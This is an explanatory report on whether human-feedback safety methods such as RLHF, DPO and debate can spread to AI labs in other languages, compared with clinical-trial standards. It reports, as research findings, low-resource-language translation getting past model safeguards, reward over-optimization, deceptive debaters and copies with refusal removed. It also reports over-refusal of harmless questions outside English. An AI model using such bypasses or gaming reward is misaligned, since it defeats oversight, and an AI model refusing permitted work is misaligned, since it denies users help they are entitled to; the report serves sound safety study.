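# Whether AI safety methods that depend on human feedback can spread to AI labs worldwide

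## What is human feedback in AI training, and why compare it with clinical trials?

Human feedback in AI training consists of people's judgments about a model's answers, which developers use to change how the model behaves. These people, called raters, compare answers, grade them, correct them, or try to provoke bad ones. AI labs (the companies, universities and public bodies that train models) use this feedback to make language models more helpful, and several of the main safety methods also depend on it.

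Those methods were developed mostly in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, found that safety training done in English does not carry over reliably to other languages, many of which lack the large sets of human judgments that the training relies on. Whether AI labs in any country, working in any language, can adopt these methods is partly a technical question. It also depends largely on who can judge an answer in Hausa, whose instructions they follow, and why anyone elsewhere would trust the result. Medicine has faced a similar problem. In 1996 an international body of drug regulators and drug companies approved a common standard for trials on people, and clinics in many countries have since learned to meet it.

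### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, over trillions of words. This trains it to continue text rather than answer questions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with only this first training supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A version with further training named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped.

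That further training goes by the name of post-training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is its best-known method. The idea behind it is that people can often recognise a good answer without being able to write down a rule for one. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. The version that became standard for language models comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

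1. Raters wrote good answers to prompts, and the lab trained the model to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a rater ranked them. Ranking four answers yields six preference comparisons (judgments that one of two answers is better); ranking nine yields 36. From the rankings for some 33,000 prompts the lab trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters will favour.
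3. The main model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the main model towards higher scores. No rater took part in this step.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the human work through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Over 96% of the data was in English.

The formula at the centre of the second step is older than the computers that run it. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* recounts, it goes back to Bradley and Terry, who in 1952 published a way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores:

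P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for answers A and B, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

One prompt that Lambert uses is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Answer A describes people who built a special rocket, walked on the moon and came home. Answer B describes the Apollo program and the collection of samples. The rater picks A. Suppose the reward model, early in its training, scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.5. The difference is −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38, so the reward model gave the rater's choice only a 38% chance. The penalty is −ln(0.38), or 0.97. Training reduces the penalty by raising r(A) and lowering r(B), while doing the same for many thousands of other pairs. If the scores end at 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability 0.82 and the penalty 0.20.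 Adding ten points to both scores would change neither the probability nor the penalty, because both depend only on the difference.

Disagreement between raters affects the same score. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference between the answers' scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.4. If the raters split evenly, the difference is zero, whether they were careless, the answers were equally good, or half the raters hold different values from the other half. The score also combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one number.

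In the third step the lab maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

where KL is a measure of how far the new model's answers have drifted from those of the model before this step, and β sets the price of drifting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the exact solution: the new model produces each answer with its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the two moon answers were equally likely before, and their scores differ by 1.5, then with β = 1 answer A becomes about 4.5 times as likely as B. With β = 0.5 it becomes 20 times as likely.

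The brake is needed because the reward model only approximates what raters want. If the lab optimizes too hard against it, the model being trained finds poor answers that score well, a failure known as reward over-optimization. The standard remedy is to have raters compare the model's latest answers, which Zhang and colleagues call "costly and slow". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes commercial RLHF as a continuing process in which labs keep updating the comparisons and the reward models. This matters a good deal for a lab with no raters of its own, because a single purchased batch of comparisons will not keep a model well behaved for long.

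### Other methods that use people

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. The solution above relates a model's best behaviour to the rewards, so with a little algebra the lab can train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lambert, who built several open models this way, finds DPO far simpler and cheaper to run and estimates that it achieves at least 80% of the full method's results. DPO reduces computing and engineering work, but on its own it doesn't reduce the raters' work, because it needs the same kind of comparisons as RLHF.

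AI feedback saves people work because a model makes the judgments in a rater's place, following written principles or a checklist. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) names Constitutional AI, a 2022 method whose principles are plain sentences, as a prominent example. With a checklist, the reward is the weighted share of items that the judging model marks as met. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a medical question, where naming the right diagnosis and recognising an emergency carry high weights and mentioning the usual treatment carries a low one. If the weights were 5, 4 and 1, an answer that gave the diagnosis and the treatment but missed the emergency would earn 6 out of 10. People can still write the principles, and someone has to check the judging model.

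In human red-teaming, raters write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers from the model, and the lab turns the successful prompts into test cases or training examples.

Debate is a proposed method for questions that a rater could not settle alone. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes two AI systems that argue over an answer before a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and wins. The judge did not need to know anything about passports beforehand, but the method assumes the judge can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

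Debate and red-teaming are safety methods, and Constitutional AI was designed to make models less harmful. RLHF and DPO are general tools that strengthen whatever behavior raters reward. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its raters prioritized helpfulness, even when a request might be harmful. They prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The safety gains were uneven. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when given the source text (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. The gain in usefulness was much clearer. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

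Lemofouet and colleagues list RLHF among the main safety techniques, and it is one when labs give raters the right instructions. But a lab could adopt RLHF in full and sell a better product without making its model much safer. Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, has a "helpful-only" version of its models during training, with no safeguards.

### What training looks like in 2026

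The InstructGPT recipe is now dated, though developers still use its parts. In Lambert's rough chronology, developers spent 2023 reproducing the basics, DPO dominated open models in 2024, and the focus in 2025 was verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code. Training models as agents, which use tools to work through many steps, followed in 2026. Much of the feedback still called "human" now comes from models. Lambert says human preferences "haven't gone away", but work on them moves more slowly and gets less attention.

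AI training may be moving away from human raters in mathematics and programming. Raters are harder to replace for safety, because no program can test an answer to someone who hints at suicide. The survey of rubric methods lists safety among the qualities that no outside check can decide, and recommends checklists for it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judging model.

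The leading labs still pay people to provide feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes post-training towards the values in a written constitution. It also describes workers hired through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning.

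### Trial sites and Good Clinical Practice

A trial site is a clinic or research centre with the staff, equipment and approvals to run a clinical trial. Large trials use many sites, often in several countries. All the sites follow one protocol, the document that sets out the trial's purpose, design and methods.

Good Clinical Practice (GCP) is the international standard for clinical trials, set by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry agree on common technical rules. The current text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). An independent ethics committee must approve the protocol and consent forms before a site enrols anyone. The guideline recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one from outside medical science and one with no tie to the institution. The investigator,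 usually a doctor, must give evidence of suitable training and show that the site has adequate staff and facilities and can recruit enough patients in the time allowed.

Every participant, or a legal representative, then gives informed consent in writing. During the trial, staff follow the protocol, document each departure from it, and report serious adverse events immediately. They also keep records that an outsider could use to check what happened. The sponsor, which is the company or institution responsible for the trial, monitors the site, and regulators may inspect it.

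Besides protecting patients, this paperwork serves the guideline's stated objective of a single standard that helps regulators in ICH countries accept one another's trial data. UK law has also required all trials to follow GCP's principles since 28 April 2026, according to the British government's guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*.

### What the two have in common

Human feedback and clinical trials both need trained people in many places who follow one protocol and produce results that strangers will trust. An AI lab's instructions to raters serve as a protocol, and its screening tests and practice rounds resemble the training of trial site staff. Labs hire raters through data companies much as trial sponsors hire contractors, but Good Clinical Practice (GCP) adds the rule that a sponsor who delegates a task stays responsible for the quality of the data.

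The trust problem appeared early, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first uses of RLHF on language models. The researchers sent Scale AI written instructions and about 100 worked examples, but even raters who understood the task the same way disagreed significantly. The researchers also called it "perilous" to judge a model with the same raters who had trained it, since a good result might only show that the model had learned those people's quirks.

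OpenAI ran a partial check in 2022. It divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose judgments they were trained on. The small drop is encouraging, but one company had recruited and trained all of these raters, for work mostly in English, so the result is only weak evidence about raters in another country.

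The comparison is imperfect because patients are the subjects of a trial, while raters are closer to measuring instruments. A blood pressure reading should mean the same thing in Lagos and Lyon, but people in the two cities may legitimately prefer different answers to a question about family or religion. Irving and Askell point out that values vary across cultures and legal systems, so no learned model of them will apply everywhere. This limits what a common standard for feedback could sensibly cover. It might set rules for how labs recruit, train and check raters and what records they keep, without prescribing which answers raters should prefer. GCP similarly governs how a trial is run without determining whether the drug works.

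The comparison with clinical trials therefore has to test three things. The first is local capacity, meaning whether enough people in a given country or language can do the work, with an organisation to train and check them. The second is whether labs agree on a common standard for the work, so that one lab can rely on another's. The third is whether labs have a reason to comply. Drug companies have an obvious reason, because they need regulators to accept their data. AI labs have a commercial reason to collect feedback that makes their products more helpful, but it is less clear what would make them pay for safety feedback in a language with few paying customers.

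### Three meanings of "spread"

A safety method can reach a new lab by three routes, and they make very different demands on raters.

The most demanding option is for the lab to recruit, train and check its own pool of raters, who work in the lab's language. This is like opening a clinical trial site. The lab decides what its raters look for and can go back to them whenever the model changes.

A lab can also use data that others collected, just as a regulator may accept a foreign trial. Lemofouet and colleagues describe how Paul and colleagues (2025) used a large model to translate existing preference data into Hindi, then filtered out the poor translations. The remaining 40,000 examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. This approach costs far less, but the data still reflects the judgments of whoever made the original comparisons.

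A lab can also inherit safety training from another lab's model, much as a country might license a drug based on another regulator's approval. It can start from an open model that already refuses dangerous requests, train its own model on another model's refusals, or transplant the layers that carry safety behaviour, as Shin and Hwang (2026) did. The lab needs no new raters, but it takes on the preferences of the people who shaped the original model. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that InstructGPT mostly reflected the preferences of their own raters and researchers, not human values in general.

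Further training can also weaken the safeguards a lab inherits with an open model. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), whose experiments the same review covers, found that training a safety-trained model on a new language can have this effect even when all the new text is harmless. A lab in a smaller language community is likely to train an open model in this way.

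## How many raters do these methods need, and how skilled must they be?

A lab that wants more control than it gets from inherited safeguards needs its own raters. The few labs that have published figures used fairly small pools of raters, who made a very large number of judgments. It is harder to say how good those judgments have to be, and the answer depends on what the raters are judging.

### The size of published rater pools

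OpenAI's pool of about 40 contractors from 2022 is still among the best documented. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a four-part test. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, ranked several answers by quality, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and marked the replies out of 7. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The pass marks were flexible, at about 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the replies.

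Once hired, these raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, about the same as researchers on an earlier summarisation project (73%). A second group from the same suppliers did not take the test and agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The test may still have been useful, since its purpose was to find people who notice harm. But scoring applicants on agreement with the researchers will tend to select people who think like them. A lab in another country could copy the format, but it would need its own reference answers.

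The 40 contractors ranked answers to roughly 830 prompts each, which yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million preference comparisons in all.

Meta collected more data, with 1,418,091 comparisons and 27,540 examples of good answers, according to *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the open model of that name. For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked how much better the chosen one was on a four-step scale. If each rater completed 100 comparisons a day (an assumed figure, not Meta's), the work would take about 57 people a year full time. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches to keep pace with the changing model.

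Only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% of comparisons and unsafe in 35%. At that rate, raters must make about 5,600 comparisons to produce 1,000 that pair a safe answer with an unsafe one. Meta also found that data from different suppliers of raters could produce markedly different models, even though the company was checking the data.

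Labs have since published less about their raters. For Llama 3, Meta gave a single figure of 10 million examples, which combined preference data with examples of good answers. Anthropic's 2026 documents describe the kinds of work hired raters do, but not the details OpenAI gave in 2022, such as how many there were, what test they passed, how often they agreed and where they came from. A new lab therefore has to plan its rater pool from figures that are three or four years old, or from university studies.

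### Why accuracy matters more than numbers

Labs often report the rate at which raters agree, but agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each rater finds it independently with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². OpenAI's 72.6% agreement rate is therefore equally consistent with raters who are right 84% of the time and raters who are right 16% of the time.

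Agreement also depends on how close the two answers are in quality. Meta's raters agreed more often when the answers differed clearly. Meta's safety reward model predicted the raters' choice 94% of the time when they called one answer "significantly better", but only 55% of the time when they saw almost no difference. Agreement rates from different labs are therefore hard to compare unless the labs used similar pairs of answers.

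A lab can try to improve accuracy by giving each comparison to three raters and taking the majority verdict. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The table shows the result for three levels of skill, with a pool of 101 raters added for contrast.

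| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | over 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 98% |
| 45% | 43% | 16% |

Adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate if each rater is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. Carelessness alone would not make raters this unreliable, because someone who guesses between two answers is still right half the time. Raters do worse than guessing when something misleads them, such as a common misconception or a well-written falsehood. RLHF can produce well-written falsehoods, since it trains models to give answers that raters like.

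The calculation also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, but people with the same schooling, news sources or instructions will share some errors. For example, raters might be right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions but only 30% of the time on the rest, where they share a misconception. Their average is still 70%, but a majority of three is now right 76% of the time instead of 78%. With 101 raters, the majority would almost never be wrong if errors were independent. With the shared misconception, its accuracy levels off at about 80% however many raters the lab hires, because it is wrong on nearly every question in the last fifth. The reward model then learns the misconception as thoroughly as it learns the correct answers.

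*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) similarly separates random error from systematic error. Repeating a question enough times removes random noise from human answers, but systematic error needs its own remedy. A lab building a pool of raters therefore has reason to recruit from several places and check some verdicts against known answers, even if that means hiring fewer people.

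### The judge threshold

Debate may improve some raters' judgments and worsen others', depending on how good their judgment already is. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. Judges who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief will reach better answers than before, but those who welcome any argument that flatters their prejudices will reach worse ones, because AI debaters trained to win will learn to supply such arguments. On this view, debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it.

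They offered this as an intuition and noted that it could fail if the zone between success and failure is very wide, or if the threshold varies so much between questions that even strong judges often fall short. They also did not know which side of the threshold most people are on.

A debate can go wrong even when the judge isn't prejudiced, as one of their informal trials shows. Two debaters argued before a layperson about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. The layperson misunderstood the question, the honest debater didn't notice, and the lying debater won. For the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

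Most of the questions that Irving and Askell wanted experiments to answer would matter to any lab building a rater pool:

- Can a lab tell good judges from bad ones without already knowing the right answers?
- Does someone who judges well in one subject also judge well in another?
- Can training make people better judges?
- Do groups judge better than individuals, and should they vote or talk?

Research on forecasting gave Irving and Askell hope that they could find or train "superjudges". The Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' results, even a year or two later.

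### What experiments with human judges have found

Most experiments since then compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people argue about a text that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Dishonest advisers in consultancies fooled them 40% of the time. When AI models argued instead of people, the difference disappeared (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy), partly because the models of the time were bad at defending wrong answers.

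Some judges did much better than others. The top half were right in at least 90% of the human debates, and the best two were right in all 36 they judged between them. Picking the best performers afterwards exaggerates their skill, but the spread somewhat supports the idea that labs could find better judges by testing them on questions with known answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with AI debaters that collected 953 human verdicts. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In consultancy, they erred most often because they could not get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence. Judges also differed less from one another in debates, which should help a lab that cannot be selective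 about whom it hires. Attention still mattered, because in 25 of the mistaken debate verdicts the judge misread the debate or missed important evidence.

The judges described above lacked information but had no particular reason to resist it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge debates on factual claims about the disease. These judges were right 70.1% of the time after the debates.

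*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, with 507 participants. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably guess wrong about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

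In debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy it slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to mean much. Debate therefore raised the average judge's accuracy above one half, the point at which majority voting starts to help. By the majority formula, three independent judges would be right by majority 37% of the time at the first accuracy level and 61% at the second. When Carro and colleagues combined real judges' verdicts into votes, using a somewhat larger set of judgments, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident judges brought it to 65.3%.

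Discussion after the debate did not improve the group results (63.0% before, 62.2% after). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists confidence weighting and discussion among the open questions in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*. This experiment favours confidence weighting, although Carro and colleagues call their group results preliminary.

Judgments that are 58% accurate are still poor training data. A lab could keep only those that judges felt sure about. In a combined sample from the same study, judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments. They made up only 27.6% of the total, so the lab would have to collect more than three and a half times as many judgments to keep the same number.

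Debate does not always help. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which short debates failed to improve accuracy on hard reading questions. Their own tests with weaker AI models as judges had mixed results, and larger panels of judges built from one model did not correct the errors those judges shared. AISI's agenda also describes human trials from 2020 in which dishonest debaters won with ambiguous wording or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

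A more basic objection is that consultancy is too easy a comparison. Its adviser is wrong half the time, whereas a modern AI model is usually right, and a judge who knows this may defer to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *Confirmation Bias*. They hired 106 English-speaking freelancers in Britain and gave each 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The judges saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was right most of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of the judges also received the model's suggestions on what to check.

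Judges with suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 alone had been right 75% of the time, so the judges would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers as they did after hours of research. Their research also made them more confident in the model's wrong answers. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took that as support for its answer.

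Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who simply consulted a leading model that was free to give its own answer. They did not test full debates, so their result does not refute the ones above. But it suggests that a lab should compare any rating method with simply deferring to the model before paying for it.

### Fluency, local knowledge and subject expertise

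The word "skilled" covers at least three different abilities, and a rater can have one without the others.

Fluency is the ability to read an answer closely and notice what is unclear, rude or evasive. This may be nearly enough for everyday questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 240,000 votes from members of the public, who compared chatbots' answers to questions they had asked themselves. The votes agreed well with those of expert raters. OpenAI does not seem to have needed native English speakers. In a survey that 19 of its contractors answered, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). Fluency may matter more on hard material. Recchia and colleagues found that judges with native-level English did somewhat better in the second wave of their study, but not in the study as a whole.

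Fluency in a language doesn't guarantee local knowledge of harm. A Portuguese speaker from Lisbon could read every answer that a chatbot gives in Mozambique without knowing which insults or rumours are dangerous there. OpenAI addressed a mild version of this problem by instructing raters that "football" shouldn't mean the American game. Its screening test addressed the serious version only by asking candidates which groups they felt comfortable judging. The researchers acknowledged that this part was subjective. A lab working in a new language would need a stricter test, such as asking candidates to explain why a message is harmful and having people from the community mark the explanations.

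Subject expertise is the hardest skill to replace with effort, as the law and surgery questions showed. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026), a paper with several AISI authors, lists limited human expertise as one of five bottlenecks in supervising AI. Labs already bring in specialists for the most dangerous topics. For example, Google asked experts to judge its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as described in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026).

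Few raters will have all three abilities, especially in a smaller language, but a lab can divide the work. Fluent raters can handle ordinary comparisons, people who know the community can judge insults and rumours, and a few doctors or chemists can check the answers that need their expertise. These specialists may not need to work in the local language if the lab can translate the answers reliably, but knowledge of what is harmful locally is harder to find outside the community.

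### When disagreement is an error and when it is a difference of values

The majority formula assumes that each question has a right answer, but many questions about harm have no simple one. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Raters differed about the same answer in 85.3% of cases, but this overstates the conflict because a 4 from one rater and a 5 from another counted as disagreement.

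The differences between groups of raters are more informative. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did for emotional awareness, or how well an answer responds to feelings. The behavior of models trained on different groups' ratings also differed by about three to five percentage points. A lab whose raters are mostly young men will therefore get a slightly different model, even if they all work carefully.

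People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so one rater cannot represent a whole gender or nationality. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Disagreement between raters comes from error when checking a fact would settle it, or when it disappears once raters have more time or information they lacked. In Irving and Askell's ideal version of this test, people would have all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. They expect some disagreements between individuals and cultures to remain even then. A lab can run a rough version by showing raters the relevant facts and arguments and asking again. If their answers converge, the first round probably contained mistakes. If they stay split along lines of politics, religion or sex, the raters probably have different values.

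Vaccaro and colleagues note that biosecurity experts disagree about how much danger AI adds. This is largely a question of fact, but nobody can yet check the answer.

How a lab handles disagreement between raters affects the model. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority verdict. Part of the gain may come from the amount of data, since majority voting reduced 5,475 toxicity ratings to at most 1,761. An AI model also did the final scoring, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Still, the result is a reason to store each rater's verdict, since a lab that keeps only the majority verdict cannot recover the others.

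A lab can also settle a question of values before training starts. Meta left out every safety pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, reasoning that people would generally prefer the safer answer. Its guidelines took priority over any rater who disagreed. That is defensible for bomb-making instructions, but less so for advice on contraception or criticism of a government, where people may disagree about what is unsafe.

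Measuring such a dispute takes more raters than checking a fact does. If a population is split 60 to 40 on whether an answer is offensive, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time, and the lab will see no disagreement. Estimating the split to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 90 raters. No lab could afford that for every comparison, but a lab could do it for a few hundred contested questions and use the results to write instructions for a much smaller pool of raters.

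## Does safety training done in English work in other languages?

A lab could save much of the cost of local raters if safety training in English also changed how a model behaves in Hausa or Thai. Safety transfer is the degree to which safety training in one language changes a model's behaviour in another. It tends to be good between English and other languages with plenty of text online. It is weaker and less predictable in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few labelled datasets. Hausa is a low-resource language even though it has over 100 million speakers.

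### An early test with translated data

*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4's answers to the same harmful requests in different languages. In nine high-resource languages, including Chinese, Russian and Turkish, at most 2% of the answers were harmful. In nine low-resource languages, between 25% and 38% were. GPT-4 also misunderstood many of the low-resource requests. In Hausa, 32% of its answers were harmful and another 24% were irrelevant, so about 42% of the relevant answers were harmful. Other studies from the period also found that translating a harmful request into a low-resource language can get it past a model's safeguards.

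The researchers then tried to close the gap in a smaller open model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They machine-translated Anthropic's public set of English preference comparisons into nine other languages and trained the model on equal amounts of data in all ten. One version was trained only to imitate the good answers. Another was then trained with RLHF, using a reward model built from the translated comparisons. A third started from a copy of Llama 2 that had already been trained on extra text in many languages.

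| Training | Harmful answers, high-resource languages | Harmful answers, low-resource languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Imitation | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Extra multilingual text, then imitation | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 points |

Compared with the untrained model, RLHF reduced harmful answers by about 11 percentage points in the high-resource languages and only 2 in the low-resource ones. RLHF also did worse than imitation alone in both groups, so it can work better than it did here. But Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which had much more thorough safety training, showed a similar pattern. Its harmful answers fell by about 45% in high-resource languages and about 20% in low-resource ones.

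The reward model explains much of the failure. Given one ethical and one harmful answer, it scored the ethical one higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones. The second figure is no better than chance, so the reward model gave RLHF no useful training signal in those languages.

### Why the training carries over badly

Shen and colleagues concluded, mainly by ruling out other explanations, that the model had been pretrained on too little text in these languages. Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages, so the gap opened during that training. The safety data was balanced across languages, so a shortage of it in Hausa or Igbo could not be the reason. Training on a low-resource language alone did not help either.

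Their direct test of the diagnosis is less convincing. The copy of Llama 2 trained on extra multilingual text gave fewer harmful answers, but the improvement was 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap between them did not change. Bad translation is another possible cause. The researchers used a fairly small translation model for both the training data and the tests, and a reward model trained on garbled Kamba would also score no better than chance.

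A newer study, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), challenges the idea that models fail to understand harmful requests in lower-resource languages. It examined models' internal activity while they read harmful and harmless requests. The two kinds of request were still distinguishable in these languages, though less clearly, but the models often answered the harmful ones anyway. On this account, the internal activity registers the harm but doesn't trigger a refusal.

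A lab on a small budget has reason to find out whether a model can recognise harm in Igbo. If it can't, the lab may need a great deal more Igbo text, but if it can, the lab may only need to strengthen the model's existing link between recognising harm and refusing.

Earlier work raised hopes that safety training might not have to be repeated in every language, because it found that the internal pattern behind refusals in one language also produced refusals in others. But only one of the 14 languages it tested, Yoruba, was truly low-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extended the test to languages such as Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The pattern transferred unevenly, depending on how well the model's safety training had worked in the language the pattern came from.

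### What safety training costs users in each language

After safety training, a model may still answer harmful requests, or it may become less useful on harmless ones, for example by refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer process. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured both problems in four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters.

They needed to compare each model with a version that had no safety training. Since developers don't release such versions, they used copies that other people had edited to remove the tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The Safety Cost in a language L is the rate at which the judge preferred the copy without safeguards:

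Cost(L) = P(unaligned model preferred to safety-trained model, in language L)

The marginal cost compares that rate with English:

Marginal cost(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English)

The judge preferred the copy of Google's Gemma 3 without safeguards 17.5% of the time in English and 38.6% of the time in Thai, a difference of 21.1 percentage points.

The researchers drew 100 questions from each of three test sets and used them in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, which gave 1,800 test items. These are the marginal costs in percentage points, averaged over the three sets:

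| | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +16.1 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +20.1 | +11.6 | +1.8 | −10.4 |
| Arabic | +19.3 | +12.9 | +4.6 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +20.1 | +12.2 | +3.8 | −13.6 |
| Thai | +21.1 | +12.5 | −1.2 | −12.4 |
| Average | +19.3 | +10.9 | +0.6 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that non-English speakers consistently bear a greater burden holds for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama 3.3 shows almost no average difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. The researchers attribute Qwen3's result to safeguards that don't activate outside English. That explanation fits Korean, where Qwen3 answered 10.2% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 6.7% in English, but not Thai, where the rate was the same as in English, or Chinese, where it was lower.

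Refusals account for only part of the loss of usefulness. On the hardest of the three test sets, the extra loss outside English closely tracked the extra refusals. On the other two, the safety-trained models refused few questions in any language, but their answers were still less useful outside English, usually because they contained fewer practical steps or covered less of the topic. A lab that only counts refusals would miss these weaker answers.

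The researchers also report that most of the non-English languages suffer a "double penalty", with less protection and a greater loss of usefulness than English. They measured protection as the fall in unsafe answers from the edited copy to the safety-trained model. For Llama 3.3, this was 22.5 points in English but only 16.8 in Korean. By their published figures, however, fewer than half of the combinations of model and language (nine of 20) have a double penalty. The differences in protection are often small, too. Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers about twice as often in Vietnamese (16.2%) as in English (7.9%), but for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 no language was three or more points worse than English.

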